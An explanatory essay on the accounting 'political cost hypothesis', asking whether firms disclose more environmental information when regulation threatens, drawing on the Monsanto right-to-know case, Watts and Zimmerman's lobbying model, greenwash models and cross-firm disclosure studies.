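# The political cost hypothesis: do firms disclose more when regulation threatens?

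## Political costs and the accounting theory that introduced them

The political cost hypothesis, which comes from accounting research, predicts that firms with more to lose politically will choose their reporting to reduce that loss. *Political costs* are a firm's potential losses from government action such as regulation, taxes or a forced break-up, including what it spends on fighting that action. The accounting researchers Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman introduced the idea in 1978 to explain why managers of very large companies might welcome an accounting rule that made their profits look smaller. Later researchers applied it to environmental reporting, predicting that large, conspicuous firms publish more when costly regulation threatens, in the hope that legislators will drop or soften the law. Whether the threat of regulation leads firms to disclose more is also a question for AI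 developers, which faced two safety bills in California, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025.

### A chemical company and a bill

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed more than 2,000 people. The following month Monsanto, a large chemical maker, offered information about the hazards of its chemicals to anyone who asked. But a few years earlier the big chemical makers had objected when the federal government proposed giving much the same information to the workers who handled the chemicals. In early February 1985 a group of House members led by James Florio of New Jersey proposed bills to make disclosure compulsory, limit hazardous air pollution and require evacuation plans for the neighbourhoods around heavy industry. The industry had defeated additional controls the year before, but after Bhopal it could not count on doing so again.

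*Concern for Safety* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) described the companies as rushing into voluntary action to "head off" costly regulation. Monsanto's spokesman instead cited heightened public concern after Bhopal and said the company thought existing laws were adequate.

Monsanto's offer was *voluntary disclosure*, meaning information that a firm publishes although no law in force requires it. The offer took fairly little extra work, because Monsanto already needed most of the material. A federal worker-safety rule issued in 1983 required chemical manufacturers to prepare a hazard sheet for each product, as Montgomery (1986) noted in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*. The House and Senate bills that followed Florio's proposals went further by requiring yearly totals of what plants released into the environment. The industry kept fighting disclosure laws while it volunteered information.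 Its trade association launched a programme in March 1985 that encouraged plant managers to tell neighbours about hazards and update emergency plans, while in New Jersey chemical companies had gone to court to overturn a state disclosure law. Pressure for disclosure was widespread, with 100 "right-to-know" bills under consideration in 35 states at the end of 1985, according to PBS's *Trade Secrets*.

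Congress passed the federal law in 1986, and the first yearly release figures were due on 1 July 1988. *Your Right To Know What You Breathe And Drink* (Russell, 1988) describes how Monsanto prepared. The company spent more than a year on slide shows, videotapes and trial runs with focus groups. In late June it briefed employees, neighbours and reporters, and pledged to cut its air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1991.

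At least three motives could lie behind these acts, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. If Monsanto opened its files in January 1985 so that Congress would leave the industry alone, that was *pre-emption*. If it expected a law regardless and started early because early adjustment is cheaper, that was *preparation*. Publishing the 1988 release figures was *compliance*, even a few days ahead of time. The pledge to cut emissions is harder to classify, since the 1986 law required reports but not reductions. Florio hoped that the new figures would build support for further environmental laws, and Union Carbide's chairman warned industry managers that frightened, angry people would "demand action", so a firm could have been complying with the 1986 law while trying to avert another.

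### What a manager gains from an accounting rule

The political cost hypothesis came from research on accounting standards. In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, Watts and Zimmerman (1978) asked why managers lobby for some standards and against others. Much of the accounting theory of the time consisted of arguments about which method was correct. Their paper led to a research programme called *positive accounting theory*, which uses managers' self-interest to explain and predict their accounting choices, without prescribing what they should choose.

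Watts and Zimmerman began by assuming that managers want more pay, including salary, bonuses, shares and perquisites, and less uncertainty about it. Accounting standards have no obvious connection to pay. A new way of calculating depreciation does not increase sales, and investors who understand the change should not pay more or less for the shares because of it. Watts and Zimmerman identified five ways an accounting change can still have financial effects.

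An accounting standard can affect managers through five channels. The first is taxes, although the effect is mostly indirect. Published accounts rarely determine a company's tax bill, but a method that becomes standard in them may later be adopted in tax law. The second is regulation in the narrow sense: a commission that sets an electricity company's prices to cover its reported costs will allow higher prices when those costs rise. The third is bookkeeping costs, the expense of producing the new figures, and the fourth is political costs. These four affect the firm's cash flow, and hence its share price and the value of the shares that managers own. The fifth, the management compensation plan, affects managers directly because many bonuses depend on reported profit.

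Bonuses and political costs give managers opposing incentives when they report profits. A manager with a profit-based bonus would like reported profits to be high, but the public tends to see high profits as a sign of monopoly. Some voters stand to gain if the state regulates, breaks up or nationalises a company, and politicians can win their votes by proposing it. Both groups can cite high profits to support their case, and trade unions can cite them when asking for higher pay. Managers can attract less of this attention by reporting lower profits.

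On this account, a firm's political costs depend heavily on its size. Watts and Zimmerman compared two American oil companies, Superior Oil, with 1974 sales of $333 million, and Exxon, with sales of $42 billion. They judged that Exxon bore considerably more cost from antitrust action, "corporate responsibility" demands and the like. They expected political costs to rise faster than size, so that a larger firm loses a larger *share* of its sales as well as more dollars. They offered the comparison as a casual observation and did not measure the costs. Later studies still rely on it. These studies need a measure of *political visibility*, the amount of attention a firm draws from voters, the press and politicians, and they very often use size as a proxy, which has its own problems.

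### Why voters check less than shareholders

The political cost argument fails if politicians adjust reported profits for companies' accounting choices. Suppose a company switches to a depreciation method that lowers its reported profit and changes nothing else. If every legislator corrected for the switch, the company would look as profitable as before and would gain nothing.

Watts and Zimmerman argue that voters and politicians correct for reporting choices less fully than shareholders do because they gain less from checking. An investor who works out that a company is more profitable than it reports can buy the shares and keep the gain. Enough investors have this incentive that the share price should end up close to what the corrected figures imply. A voter who does the same work gets almost nothing for it, because one vote hardly ever decides anything and the benefits of a better policy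 would go to everyone, whether or not they had checked the accounts. Politicians also have little incentive to check, since they win more support by talking about soaring profits than by explaining depreciation. The theory allows for some correction, as long as the reported figures still mislead people enough to affect what legislators do.

The whole hypothesis depends on this step, which is more an assumption about incentives than a finding. The assumption looks weakest where an organised group has a strong reason to do the checking for everyone else, such as a union in wage talks, a competitor, a newspaper or an environmental organisation.

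The chemical figures of 1988 roughly illustrate both possibilities. An official in Missouri's Department of Natural Resources, who had one temporary clerk and two unfilled posts, told Russell that the reports were filling his cabinets and that "we have no idea what it means." A local environmental coalition in the state admitted that it also lacked the capacity to analyse them. Monsanto's account of its numbers therefore met little opposition in St. Louis. In San Jose, however, the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition added up the releases of 25 companies and publicised a "Dirty Dozen", and the companies ended up disputing the coalition's totals. How much a firm can gain by choosing what to report probably varies a good deal from place to place, depending on who is there to read the reports.

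### The lobbying model and its test

Having explained what managers want from a standard, Watts and Zimmerman asked when they would bother to say so. Writing to a standard-setting body costs staff time, and one letter rarely changes the outcome. A manager compares the cost with the expected gain. If *L* is the firm's loss should the standard be adopted, *p* the probability of adoption without the firm's letter, *q* the probability with it, and *C* the cost of writing, the firm lobbies when

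(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

In their example, a firm would lose $100,000 under the proposed standard, and its letter would lower the probability of adoption from 0.60 to 0.59. The expected gain is 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000. The letter is worth writing if it costs less than that, even though the standard will probably still be adopted.

A firm's size affects *L*, the amount it stands to lose. With the same one-point change in probability, a firm that stood to lose $10 million would have an expected gain of $100,000 from its letter, and could afford to send a team of lawyers. Small firms may dislike a rule just as much in proportion to their size and still not write. The same calculation applies to a firm that wants the standard, except that *L* is the benefit and the letter raises the probability of adoption.

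They tested the model on a proposal from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets reporting rules for American companies. In 1974 the board invited comments on general price level adjustments, a method of restating accounts for inflation. Inflation was high, and the method would have raised reported profits at some firms and lowered them at others. A company with a lot of old plant would report lower profits, because restating the plant's original price in current dollars would increase depreciation. A company with heavy debts would report a gain, because inflation reduces the real value of what it owes.

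Under the model, large firms whose reported profits would fall should support the change, because the political relief is worth more to them than the extra bookkeeping. Smaller firms whose profits would fall have little political cost to avoid, so the bookkeeping matters more to them, and they should oppose the change or stay silent. Firms of any size whose profits would rise should oppose it, because they face both more bookkeeping and more political attention.

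Watts and Zimmerman drew their evidence from submissions by 53 corporations. Eighteen favoured the adjustments, 34 opposed them, and the researchers dropped one. Among the firms whose reported profits would have fallen, the larger ones were more likely to favour the adjustments. With the direction of the profit change held constant, size was the most important factor in explaining the firms' positions. The theory predicts this pattern, which would otherwise be slightly odd, because large companies were supporting a rule that would make them look less successful.

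Still, the test is small. The 52 remaining firms had all chosen to write, and the model implies that firms that write differ from those that do not. For many firms, Watts and Zimmerman also had to estimate whether profits would rise or fall, because companies did not publish inflation-adjusted accounts.

The more serious problem is that company size could matter for reasons unrelated to politics. A very large company can spread the expense of a second set of figures over far more revenue, so lower relative bookkeeping costs might produce some of the same pattern. The test also covers only what managers asked for in their letters. It provides no evidence that lower reported profits ever spared a company a regulation or an antitrust suit.

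### From lower profits to more disclosure

Reference works still describe the hypothesis in its original form. EBSCO's *Positive accounting* lists it with two others, about managers' bonuses and the terms of a firm's debts, and defines it as the idea that firms may report lower profits to evade regulatory scrutiny. That definition does not mention environmental reporting, and the 1978 paper barely touches on it. Watts and Zimmerman mention "social responsibility campaigns in the media" once, as one of several devices that companies use against government intrusion, along with lobbying and choosing accounting methods that lower reported profits. Their model and test concern accounting methods and lobbying. The literature on environmental disclosure grew from that one phrase, an extension that the accounting scholar Markus Milne later criticised.

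A company that reports lower profits is trying to be noticed less, while one that publishes its chemical hazards, as Monsanto did, invites people to look. Both could reduce political costs, but for different reasons, and Watts and Zimmerman never explained why disclosure would do so.

### Two other explanations for the same disclosure

A competing explanation, *legitimacy theory*, holds that firms disclose to keep society's acceptance, especially when their conduct is in doubt. On this view, firms address the general public and respond to events that damage their standing, whether or not a legislature is considering a bill. Monsanto's spokesman gave roughly this explanation in 1985. Vourvachis, in a thesis on corporate social reporting, likewise concluded that organisations report mainly to be seen as acting legitimately and to limit threats to their image while staying profitable.

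The two theories are hard to compare because disasters damage reputations and prompt proposed legislation at the same time. Omran and El-Galfy (2014), in *Theoretical perspectives on corporate disclosure*, surveyed seven theories and found none that fits every situation. The most relevant case here is that of companies responding to government or public pressure for social information. For these companies, Omran and El-Galfy thought political economy theory was a better explanation than positive accounting theory. Political economy theory treats company reports as part of wider social and political conflict.

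*Voluntary disclosure theory* predicts that the cleanest firms disclose most. Firms that perform well disclose to set themselves apart from poor performers, who cannot publish equally good figures without lying. Readers who know this will suspect silent firms, which pushes the next-best performers to publish as well. Legitimacy theory instead predicts most disclosure from firms whose record is in question. The political cost hypothesis by itself gives no clear prediction about how performance affects disclosure, because it ties disclosure to what a firm could lose from government action, and a clean firm in a threatened industry may have plenty to lose.

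Monsanto does not fit the performance explanation well. Of the five largest American chemical producers, whose 1987 releases Russell collected, it had the second-highest total, roughly 300 million pounds, most of it injected into underground wells. Union Carbide reported about 9 million. Yet Monsanto was among the companies that took the lead in presenting their figures to the public. Pounds are a poor measure of harm, and the law would have required the figures to be made public within months anyway. Monsanto could still choose when to publish them and what to publish with them, and it included a promise to cut releases.

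## Why disclosure might head off a law, and when it would not

Watts and Zimmerman explained why a large company might want to report lower profits. Why the same company would publish more about its pollution needs a separate argument, which rests on four premises:

1. The law would cost the firm money.
2. Disclosure changes what politicians or voters believe about the firm, or what they want done about it.
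3. That change makes the law less likely to pass, or makes it milder.
4. The firm gains more from this than it spends on disclosing.

The formula for lobbying extends to this case. Let *p* be the chance that the law passes if the firm stays silent and *L* the firm's loss under it. Let *q* be the chance if the firm discloses, *M* its loss under whatever law then passes, and *C* the full cost of disclosing, including any trouble that the report attracts. Disclosure pays when

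*pL* − *qM* > *C*.

If disclosure does not soften the law, *M* equals *L* and the formula is the same as the one for writing a letter. But *q* need not be smaller than *p*, because a report can also make a law more likely.

### Where the premises are weak

A law can help some of the firms it covers. Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons why a company might cut pollution voluntarily. One is to deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards. Another is to encourage tighter standards, because a firm that already meets them gains when its rivals have to spend money catching up. An outsider who sees only the voluntary cuts cannot tell which reason the firm had. In 1985, chemical makers faced right-to-know bills in 35 states, and some might reasonably have preferred a single federal law.

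The claim that disclosure changes minds is hard to reconcile with the original hypothesis. If voters have too little to gain from checking a company's accounts, they are unlikely to read its environmental report either. They hear about its profits in headlines and speeches, but rarely about its solvent releases. Disclosure therefore has to influence opinion through people with a reason to read it, such as reporters, legislative staff, regulators and environmental groups, who are also the most likely to notice what a company left out.

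In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) define the term as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while holding back the bad, so that the company looks better than it is. One of their examples is a federal programme, created under a 1992 energy law, that let American electric utilities voluntarily report figures on their greenhouse gas emissions. A utility could legally report on single projects and omit its total. Participating utilities reported reductions for 1995 to 2003, but their actual emissions rose over those years, while the emissions of utilities outside the programme fell.

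Managers also seem to choose which readers to write for. Toms (2008), in *Asymmetric Response*, counted the sentences on social and environmental matters in the annual reports of about 125 companies for the year 2000, most of them in oil and gas. Companies listed on more foreign stock exchanges disclosed more. Companies that worked in more countries did not clearly do so, although they would have if managers felt equally answerable to everyone they affected. Toms concluded that managers serve investors first, the public at home second and people living near their foreign operations last. The order of the last two is less secure than the finding about stock exchanges, because the measures of conditions in different countries overlapped heavily. The result only partly supports the political cost hypothesis. The public at home has votes and lobbying power, as the hypothesis requires, but managers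 put investors first, and a report that satisfies investors may not satisfy legislators.

Some evidence suggests that firms adjust what they publish when officials can grant them something. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* summarises research by the economist Thomas Lyon, which found that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to greenwash. Lyon's explanation was that companies communicate according to "who's watching them most closely." The same may not hold for legislation, because getting a permit is a narrower goal than defeating a bill, and a single official may be easier to persuade than a legislature.

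Even if a report improves a firm's reputation, the law may still pass. Legislators often act because of the worst firms in an industry, and a good report from a leading firm does not change what those firms are doing. It may even help the bill's supporters, who can point out that a leading firm already publishes the information and is still in business.

When an industry volunteers something and no law follows, the voluntary action may not have prevented the law. Earlier models treated voluntary agreements between government and industry as an inexpensive way to pre-empt conventional regulation. In Lyon's (2000) model, in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, they can instead be weak substitutes that governments adopt because political opposition has already made an environmental tax infeasible.

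Disclosure also has to help a firm more than it hurts it, and a report can attract criticism as well as take up staff time. Lyon and Maxwell describe how activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave BP a mock award for greenwash, citing a rebranding campaign that highlighted its renewable energy but not its oil exploration. Exxon, which had spent years questioning climate change, drew less attention from the activists. Managers interviewed for a 2005 study that Lyon and Maxwell cite worried that publicising their good works would look self-serving, and many said they hardly tried to.

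Some environmental action may pay for itself without any political benefit. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, in which case cutting it also cuts costs. Such a firm has good news to publish whether or not a bill is pending.

### Milne's objection

In *Positive Accounting Theory, Political Costs and Social Disclosure Analyses* (*Critical Perspectives on Accounting*, 2002), Markus Milne criticised the argument by going back to its origin, the 1978 paper, and asking whether it contained a theory of social disclosure at all.

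Milne argued that Watts and Zimmerman's reasoning does not extend to social and environmental disclosure. Watts and Zimmerman had in mind the large oil companies, whose high profits made them political targets in the 1970s, and a report on oil spills does not change the profit figure.

The paper's one remark on "social responsibility campaigns in the media" does not close this gap. Milne thought it probably referred to advocacy advertising, in which a company pays for space to argue its side of a public question. This is lobbying addressed to the public, and it bears little resemblance to the environmental section of an annual report, where later researchers looked for the effect.

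As those later researchers applied the idea to social reporting, they also widened "political costs" from losses through government action to pressure from society more generally, and their theory became hard to distinguish from legitimacy theory or other social explanations. If any outside pressure counts as a political cost, almost any disclosure by a large company supports both the hypothesis and its rivals. Toms lists Milne among several critics who found studies in this field poorly specified, short of theory or unable to discriminate between hypotheses.

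Overlap between theories is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the threat of a law leads firms to disclose more, because the answer depends on separating that motive from the others. The problem remains even if, as Gray, Kouhy and Lavers (1995) argued in *Corporate social and environmental reporting*, political economy theory, legitimacy theory and stakeholder theory (the view that firms answer to the groups whose support they need) do not have to compete. They may well be right that several motives operate together in the same company.

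A better reply is that Milne reads the 1978 paper correctly, but the hypothesis can still be sound even if the people credited with it never quite stated it. It needs an explanation of how voluntary action could weaken the demand for a law, and a definition of political costs narrow enough to test. The definition is easy to restore by counting only losses through government action, as Watts and Zimmerman did. Economists working separately from the accounting literature had published an explanation two years before Milne's article appeared.

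### Giving citizens less to fight for

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that political action is expensive for ordinary people, who have to organise, raise money and lobby against industry opposition to get a law. In their model, firms first decide how far to restrain themselves. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, the two sides fight over it; otherwise, the voluntary restraint stands.

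Suppose a law would cut an industry's pollution by 50 percent, each percentage point is worth $1 million to local residents, and organising would cost the residents $20 million. For simplicity, assume they always win if they organise. If the firms do nothing, the residents organise, because the law is worth $50 million to them, or $30 million after their costs.

If the firms first cut pollution by 10 percent, the law would add another 40 points, worth $40 million, and residents would still organise. If they cut it by 30 percent, the law would add only 20 points, worth exactly what organising costs. Residents would then have no reason to fight, and the firms would avoid the last and probably most expensive part of the cleanup. The air would be dirtier than under the law, but residents would be no worse off than if they had fought and won, because they would have got the smaller cut without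 paying to organise.

When companies voluntarily pollute less, citizens have less to gain from entering politics, because the plants are already cleaner. Maxwell and colleagues contrast this with how companies usually keep a competitor out of a market, which is by making entry less profitable. Voluntary restraint leaves citizens better off even if they do enter politics.

The cost of organising determines how much the firms have to do. If it is more than $50 million in the example, no one will fight for the law and the firms can ignore the threat. If it falls to $5 million, they have to cut pollution by 45 percent to keep residents from organising. Firms should therefore voluntarily cut more pollution where citizens are better organised. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on releases of toxic chemicals. They took rising membership in conservation groups as a sign of a greater threat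 of regulation, and found that firms responded by cutting their releases.

That finding supports the model, but places with many conservationists also have customers, employees and neighbours who care about pollution. Firms might be responding to them rather than to the threat of legislation. Legitimacy theory would predict much the same result.

The more important limit is that the model concerns what firms do, not what they disclose. Residents don't campaign for a law because the air is already cleaner, and publishing a report doesn't make it cleaner. The logic applies to disclosure most directly when the threatened law would itself require disclosure. A company that publishes its chemical hazards gives right-to-know campaigners part of what they want, so they have less to gain by continuing. The same publication is a much weaker substitute for a limit on emissions, because it has to persuade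 people that the limit is unnecessary. Whether it does depends on what the figures show and whether anyone believes them.

### When a firm with a good record goes quiet

In their model of greenwash, Lyon and Maxwell considered what outsiders would believe about a firm's disclosures. The firm has two activities, each of which turns out well for the environment with probability *r* and badly otherwise. Managers learn each result early with probability *θ*. They can withhold a result but cannot lie about it, because outsiders can verify whatever they publish. Investors then set the firm's share price based on what they infer from the published and missing results.

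An activist watches the firm and investigates if managers publish a success in one activity but don't mention the other. With probability *α* the investigation exposes a failure that managers knew about and hid, and the resulting campaign costs the firm *P*. The activist punishes hypocrisy rather than bad results as such, so a firm that has said nothing is safe.

Managers who have only good news publish it, and those who have only bad news withhold it. The choice is harder when they know of both a success and a failure. They can publish both, publish neither, or publish only the success and risk being found out.

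Suppose that a success adds $100 million to a firm's value, a failure adds nothing, and managers learn half of the results early. A firm that publishes its mixed record in full is worth $100 million. If it says nothing, its value depends on its reputation. Under the model's formulas, a silent firm with an 80 percent chance of success on each activity is worth about $127 million, because investors expect good results and cannot tell whether the firm is hiding bad ones or has not yet learned them. A silent firm with a 40 percent chance is worth only about $50 million, because investors expected little from it and take the absence of good news as confirmation.

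If nobody checks, both firms do best by publishing only the success, which makes the first firm worth about $167 million and the second about $125 million. If an activist's campaigns carry an expected penalty, *αP*, of $100 million, neither firm will greenwash. The firm with the poor reputation will publish everything, while the firm with the good reputation will publish nothing, or "clam up," as Lyon and Maxwell put it.

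When the expected penalty is at least as large as the gap between a success and a failure, firms whose chance of success is below *r* = 1/(2 − *θ*) disclose a mixed record in full, and those above it stay silent. This threshold is about 67 percent if managers learn half the results. It rises to about 91 percent if they learn 90 percent of them, so the firm with an 80 percent chance of success would now disclose. Investors who know that a company measures its pollution carefully do not mistake its silence for ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which are procedures for tracking a company's effects on the environment. With weaker penalties, the pattern is less clear, and firms with middling prospects continue to greenwash.

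Disclosure therefore need not rise or fall steadily as firms get cleaner. When penalties are heavy and managers learn half the results, a firm with a 60 percent chance of success publishes 0.72 results on average. At 70 percent the average falls to about 0.60, because the firm is now above the threshold at which it hides mixed records. At 80 percent the average returns to 0.72, because purely good records are more common. Lyon and Maxwell offer this as a reason some studies find more disclosure among polluters and others find more among clean firms. Researchers who do not account for the pressure on each firm may find either pattern.

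The model's audience is investors and activists, and Lyon and Maxwell distinguish greenwash from lobbying, which targets public decision-makers. Applying the model to legislation means replacing the activist's penalty with a higher chance that a law passes. That substitution seems fair, since a company caught hiding harm during a debate over a bill has probably made the bill more likely to pass.

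### One bill and two firms

Suppose that a bill to limit emissions has a 40 percent chance of passing, and that it would cost a large firm $200 million and a small firm $2 million. The large firm can publish an environmental report for $1.5 million. Because legislators know the company, the report lowers the bill's chance to 38 percent. The expected gain is 0.02 × $200 million, or $4 million, which is more than the report costs, so the firm publishes. The gain would be the same if the report left the chance at 40 percent but persuaded legislators to reduce the bill's cost to the firm to $190 million.

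A report would cost the small firm $300,000. Even if legislators gave it as much attention as the large firm's report, which they would not, the small firm would gain only 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000, so it does not publish. When the large firm publishes, the small one gets the same $40,000 benefit without spending anything.

Large firms can free-ride on each other too. Suppose five firms each have $200 million at stake, and publishing a report now costs a firm $6 million because competitors learn from it. Each report lowers the bill's chance of passing by two percentage points. If all five publish, the chance falls by ten points, and each firm gains $20 million, or $14 million after the cost of its report. But a firm that stays silent while the other four publish gains $16 million and bears no cost. Every firm has the same reason to hold back, so none publishes, and all five are worse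 off than if they all had.

A trade association could prevent free-riding by making publication a condition of membership. The chemical industry's 1985 programme was a less strict version of this. Free-riding is not a problem if a report costs only $1.5 million, because each firm's own gain of $4 million covers the cost whatever the others do. It is therefore a bigger obstacle to expensive disclosures than to cheap ones, and the cheap ones often reveal the least.

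So far the reports have contained good news. Return to the single large firm with its $1.5 million report, and suppose its records show that some of its plants are clean and others leak far more than anyone in the legislature suspects. Publishing everything would raise the bill's chance from 40 to 50 percent. Publishing only the good news would lower it to 38 percent, unless a reporter or former employee revealed the rest, in which case the chance would jump to 70 percent. If the firm says nothing the chance stays at 40 percent, or rises to 60 percent if the records leak. The firm's best choice depends on how likely a leak is:

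| Chance of a leak | Bill's chance if the firm says nothing | If it publishes only the good news | If it publishes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41.0% | **39.6%** | 50.0% |
| 30% | **46.0%** | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 54.0% | 60.4% | **50.0%** |

The figures in bold mark the firm's best choices, and the cost of the report is too small to change any of them. When a leak is unlikely, the firm greenwashes. If the chance of a leak is 30 percent, it discloses nothing, like the firm with the good reputation in Lyon and Maxwell's model. If the chance is 70 percent, it publishes everything, even though this makes the bill more likely to pass than before, because waiting for the leak would be worse.

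A researcher who observed only the last case would see a threatened firm disclose more while a bill gained support. The firm would be reducing its political costs, as the hypothesis predicts, but it would not have headed off the law. Evidence that threatened firms disclose more therefore does not show that disclosure heads off laws. To show that, a researcher needs some idea of what would have happened to the bill without the disclosure.

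### Preparing for a law instead of averting one

Preparing early saves money only if the law is likely enough to pass. Suppose a company can build a reporting system for $3 million over two years, or for $5 million in a rush once a law has passed. Building early costs less on average only if the chance of the law is above 60 percent, since 0.6 × $5 million is $3 million.

A company that discloses to prepare for a law takes the chance of passage as given, while one that discloses to pre-empt the law is trying to lower that chance. Preparation should therefore increase steadily as passage becomes more certain, while pre-emption should be strongest when legislators are still undecided. After enactment, preparation continues until the law takes effect, as Monsanto's did before July 1988, but it is too late for pre-emption unless the company hopes to weaken the detailed rules or avert the next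 law.

Preparation and pre-emption should also involve different firms. A medium-sized company that the bill would cover but no legislator has heard of has good reason to prepare for the law and little reason to try to pre-empt it. A company that the bill exempts has no reason to prepare for it. If such a company starts publishing the information anyway, it may be worried about a broader law later or have motives unrelated to legislation.

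A company can also prepare for a law without publishing anything, by installing meters, training staff and drafting reports privately. But an attempt to head off the law fails if nobody outside the company knows about it. Early publication is therefore somewhat better evidence than early spending that a company is trying to head off a law, although it might also publish early to practise, or to explain its figures before others interpret them.

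The defeat of the bill offers another test, though an imperfect one, of whether companies were disclosing to prevent the law or to prepare for it. If they were trying to prevent it, disclosure should fall only once the threat has gone, for instance because an election has put the bill's opponents firmly in control. If supporters plan to reintroduce the bill next year, these companies will keep publishing. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary restraint keeps citizens from organising, and a firm that abandoned it would give them reason to start again. A company that was preparing for the law may also keep publishing, because it has already paid for a reporting system.

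The other two explanations depend much less on the bill. In legitimacy theory, firms respond to public doubts, which can outlast a bill or never lead to one. Lyon and Maxwell note that the standard economic models behind voluntary disclosure theory typically leave out regulatory threats. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own, though real firms may have several motives at once.

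| Explanation | Who discloses most | When | What they publish | If the bill dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Firms with much to lose and enough prominence to influence the outcome | While legislators are still undecided | Answers to the bill's supporters, or a voluntary version of what the bill demands | Disclosure falls if the threat is gone, and continues if the bill could return |
| Preparation | Firms the law would cover, including obscure ones | As passage becomes more certain, and between enactment and the deadline | The items the bill lists, in the form it requires | New work stops, though systems already built may stay in use |
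| Legitimacy theory | Firms whose conduct the public doubts | After accidents, scandals or bad publicity | Explanations, reassurance and favourable context | Little change while public concern lasts |
| Voluntary disclosure theory | Firms with better records than their competitors | Whenever they have good results to show | Verifiable figures that poor performers cannot match | No change |

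## Comparisons of large and small, visible and obscure firms

The oldest way to test the political cost hypothesis on environmental reporting is to compare many firms in a single year. Researchers collect annual reports, score the social or environmental information in each, and look for traits shared by the firms that disclose the most, especially traits that suggest high political costs.

The score usually comes from counting. A coder goes through each report with a checklist of topics and tallies the sentences or pages that fit. The researcher then fits an equation of roughly this form:

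disclosure = *a* + *b* × size + *c* × industry + *d* × profitability + error

Here *b* is how much disclosure rises with size among firms in the same industry with the same profitability. Researchers often measure size as the logarithm of sales or assets, so a step from $1 billion to $2 billion in sales counts the same as one from $10 billion to $20 billion.

*Corporate Characteristics & Social Responsibility Reporting* (Maheshwari, 1992) applied this design to 100 annual reports from ten industries. It sorted disclosures into seven categories, including environment, energy and product safety. It then tested whether the number of disclosures varied with a company's size, industry and profitability, and with whether it had a social responsibility committee. Together these four traits explained 28 percent of the variation in total disclosures, and size was the most significant.

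Many other researchers have found that larger firms disclose more. In New Zealand, Hackston and Milne (1996) found that size and industry both predicted social and environmental disclosure, whether they counted pages or sentences. (Milne later criticised attempts to explain such disclosure by positive accounting theory.) But Toms cites two studies that found no link with size, Roberts (1992) on American firms and Ng (1985) on New Zealand firms.

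Hackston and Milne also found that profitability made no significant difference to how much social information firms published, whether they used current or earlier profits. This fits poorly with the original hypothesis, in which high profits attract politicians' attention. If firms published social information to offset that attention, more profitable firms should have published more of it.

Industry is the other common proxy for political costs. Watts and Zimmerman used oil as their example of a politically exposed business, and Toms reports that Ness and Mirza's 1991 study of British companies found higher disclosure in the oil industry. But as Toms describes it, their argument was about shareholders, with managers emphasising social and environmental performance as shareholders become aware of its effects. In Toms's own sample of multinationals, however, with other traits held constant,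 oil companies disclosed about as much as transport companies, while chemical companies disclosed significantly more.

Belkaoui and Karpik (1989), in *Determinants of the Corporate Decision to Disclose Social Information*, proposed that a firm's decision to disclose depends on its social performance, political visibility, financial position and economic performance. They found that social performance and political visibility mattered most. This appears to support the hypothesis directly, but only to the extent that their proxies capture political visibility. Like many others, they measured size by the logarithm of sales.

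### What else size measures

Large firms differ from small ones in several ways that affect disclosure and have little to do with legislation. They usually have more investors, who may want social information to judge risks. They also have more to report. If every company wrote two sentences about each of its plants, a company with 40 plants would publish 80 sentences and one with five would publish ten, even if no legislator had ever proposed a rule for either. Large firms can also spread the cost of reporting over more revenue, which already complicated Watts and Zimmerman's own test.

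Press coverage is harder to separate from political costs. Newspapers write more about large companies, which makes those companies more politically visible. But a company might respond to bad coverage with more disclosure because it worries about customers or its standing in the community, as legitimacy theory predicts. Better data on press attention would therefore improve the measurement of visibility but would not show why visible firms disclose.

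In Toms's data, the correlation between a company's size and the number of countries it worked in was 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Larger companies also tended to have more foreign stock listings and less volatile share prices. Each additional listing was associated with about 25 percent more disclosure, and companies with volatile shares disclosed less. If a study left out listings and volatility, some of their effect would appear to come from size.

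Size remained a strong predictor in all of Toms's models, even with other variables included. This was also true of the models that used sentences per page to measure how prominent social matters were relative to a company's other disclosures, so longer reports are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The rest could reflect political exposure, lower reporting costs, press attention or some mixture of them, and measuring sales more precisely will not separate these explanations.

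Very large firms can also distort the estimates. Toms dropped Royal Dutch Shell from the regressions because it influenced the results disproportionately. The most politically exposed companies are often few and unusual, so a test of the hypothesis can depend heavily on them.

### More direct measures of visibility and risk

Because size measures so many things, some researchers looked for closer measures of political attention. Panchapakesan and McKinnon (1992) tried to measure political visibility directly. Lim and McKinnon (1993), in *Voluntary Disclosure by NSW Statutory Authorities*, studied visibility among 50 commercial and semi-commercial authorities that the Australian state of New South Wales had set up by law. The data came from 1984, the year before the state enacted detailed disclosure requirements for these authorities.

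Lim and McKinnon predicted that more visible authorities would volunteer more information, but only where it was not sensitive. As predicted, these authorities published more non-sensitive information, both financial and non-financial, but not more of the sensitive kind.

This finding is more informative than another correlation with size. Public authorities do not have private shareholders to win over as companies do, which weakens the explanation that disclosure is aimed at investors. And if visible authorities had disclosed more simply because they had more staff and more to report, they would probably have published more sensitive information as well. The study found no such increase, which suggests that managers chose what to release with an audience in mind. With only 50 authorities, though, it could have missed a modest link between visibility and sensitive disclosure.

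The timing is suggestive but hard to interpret. An authority that published more in 1984 might have been trying to show legislators that a law was unnecessary, or preparing for one. It might also have published just as much in 1980. If it was trying to avert the law, it failed. The result also may not apply to private companies, such as a chemical maker facing a pollution bill, because the state created the public authorities and can reorganise them.

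Toms measured political exposure differently, using scores from the International Country Risk Guide, which rates conditions in different countries. For each company, Toms averaged the political risk of all the countries in which it operated, weighting each equally. Companies exposed to more political risk abroad published more sentences on social and environmental matters. Higher risk in a company's home country was also associated with more disclosure in some of the models.

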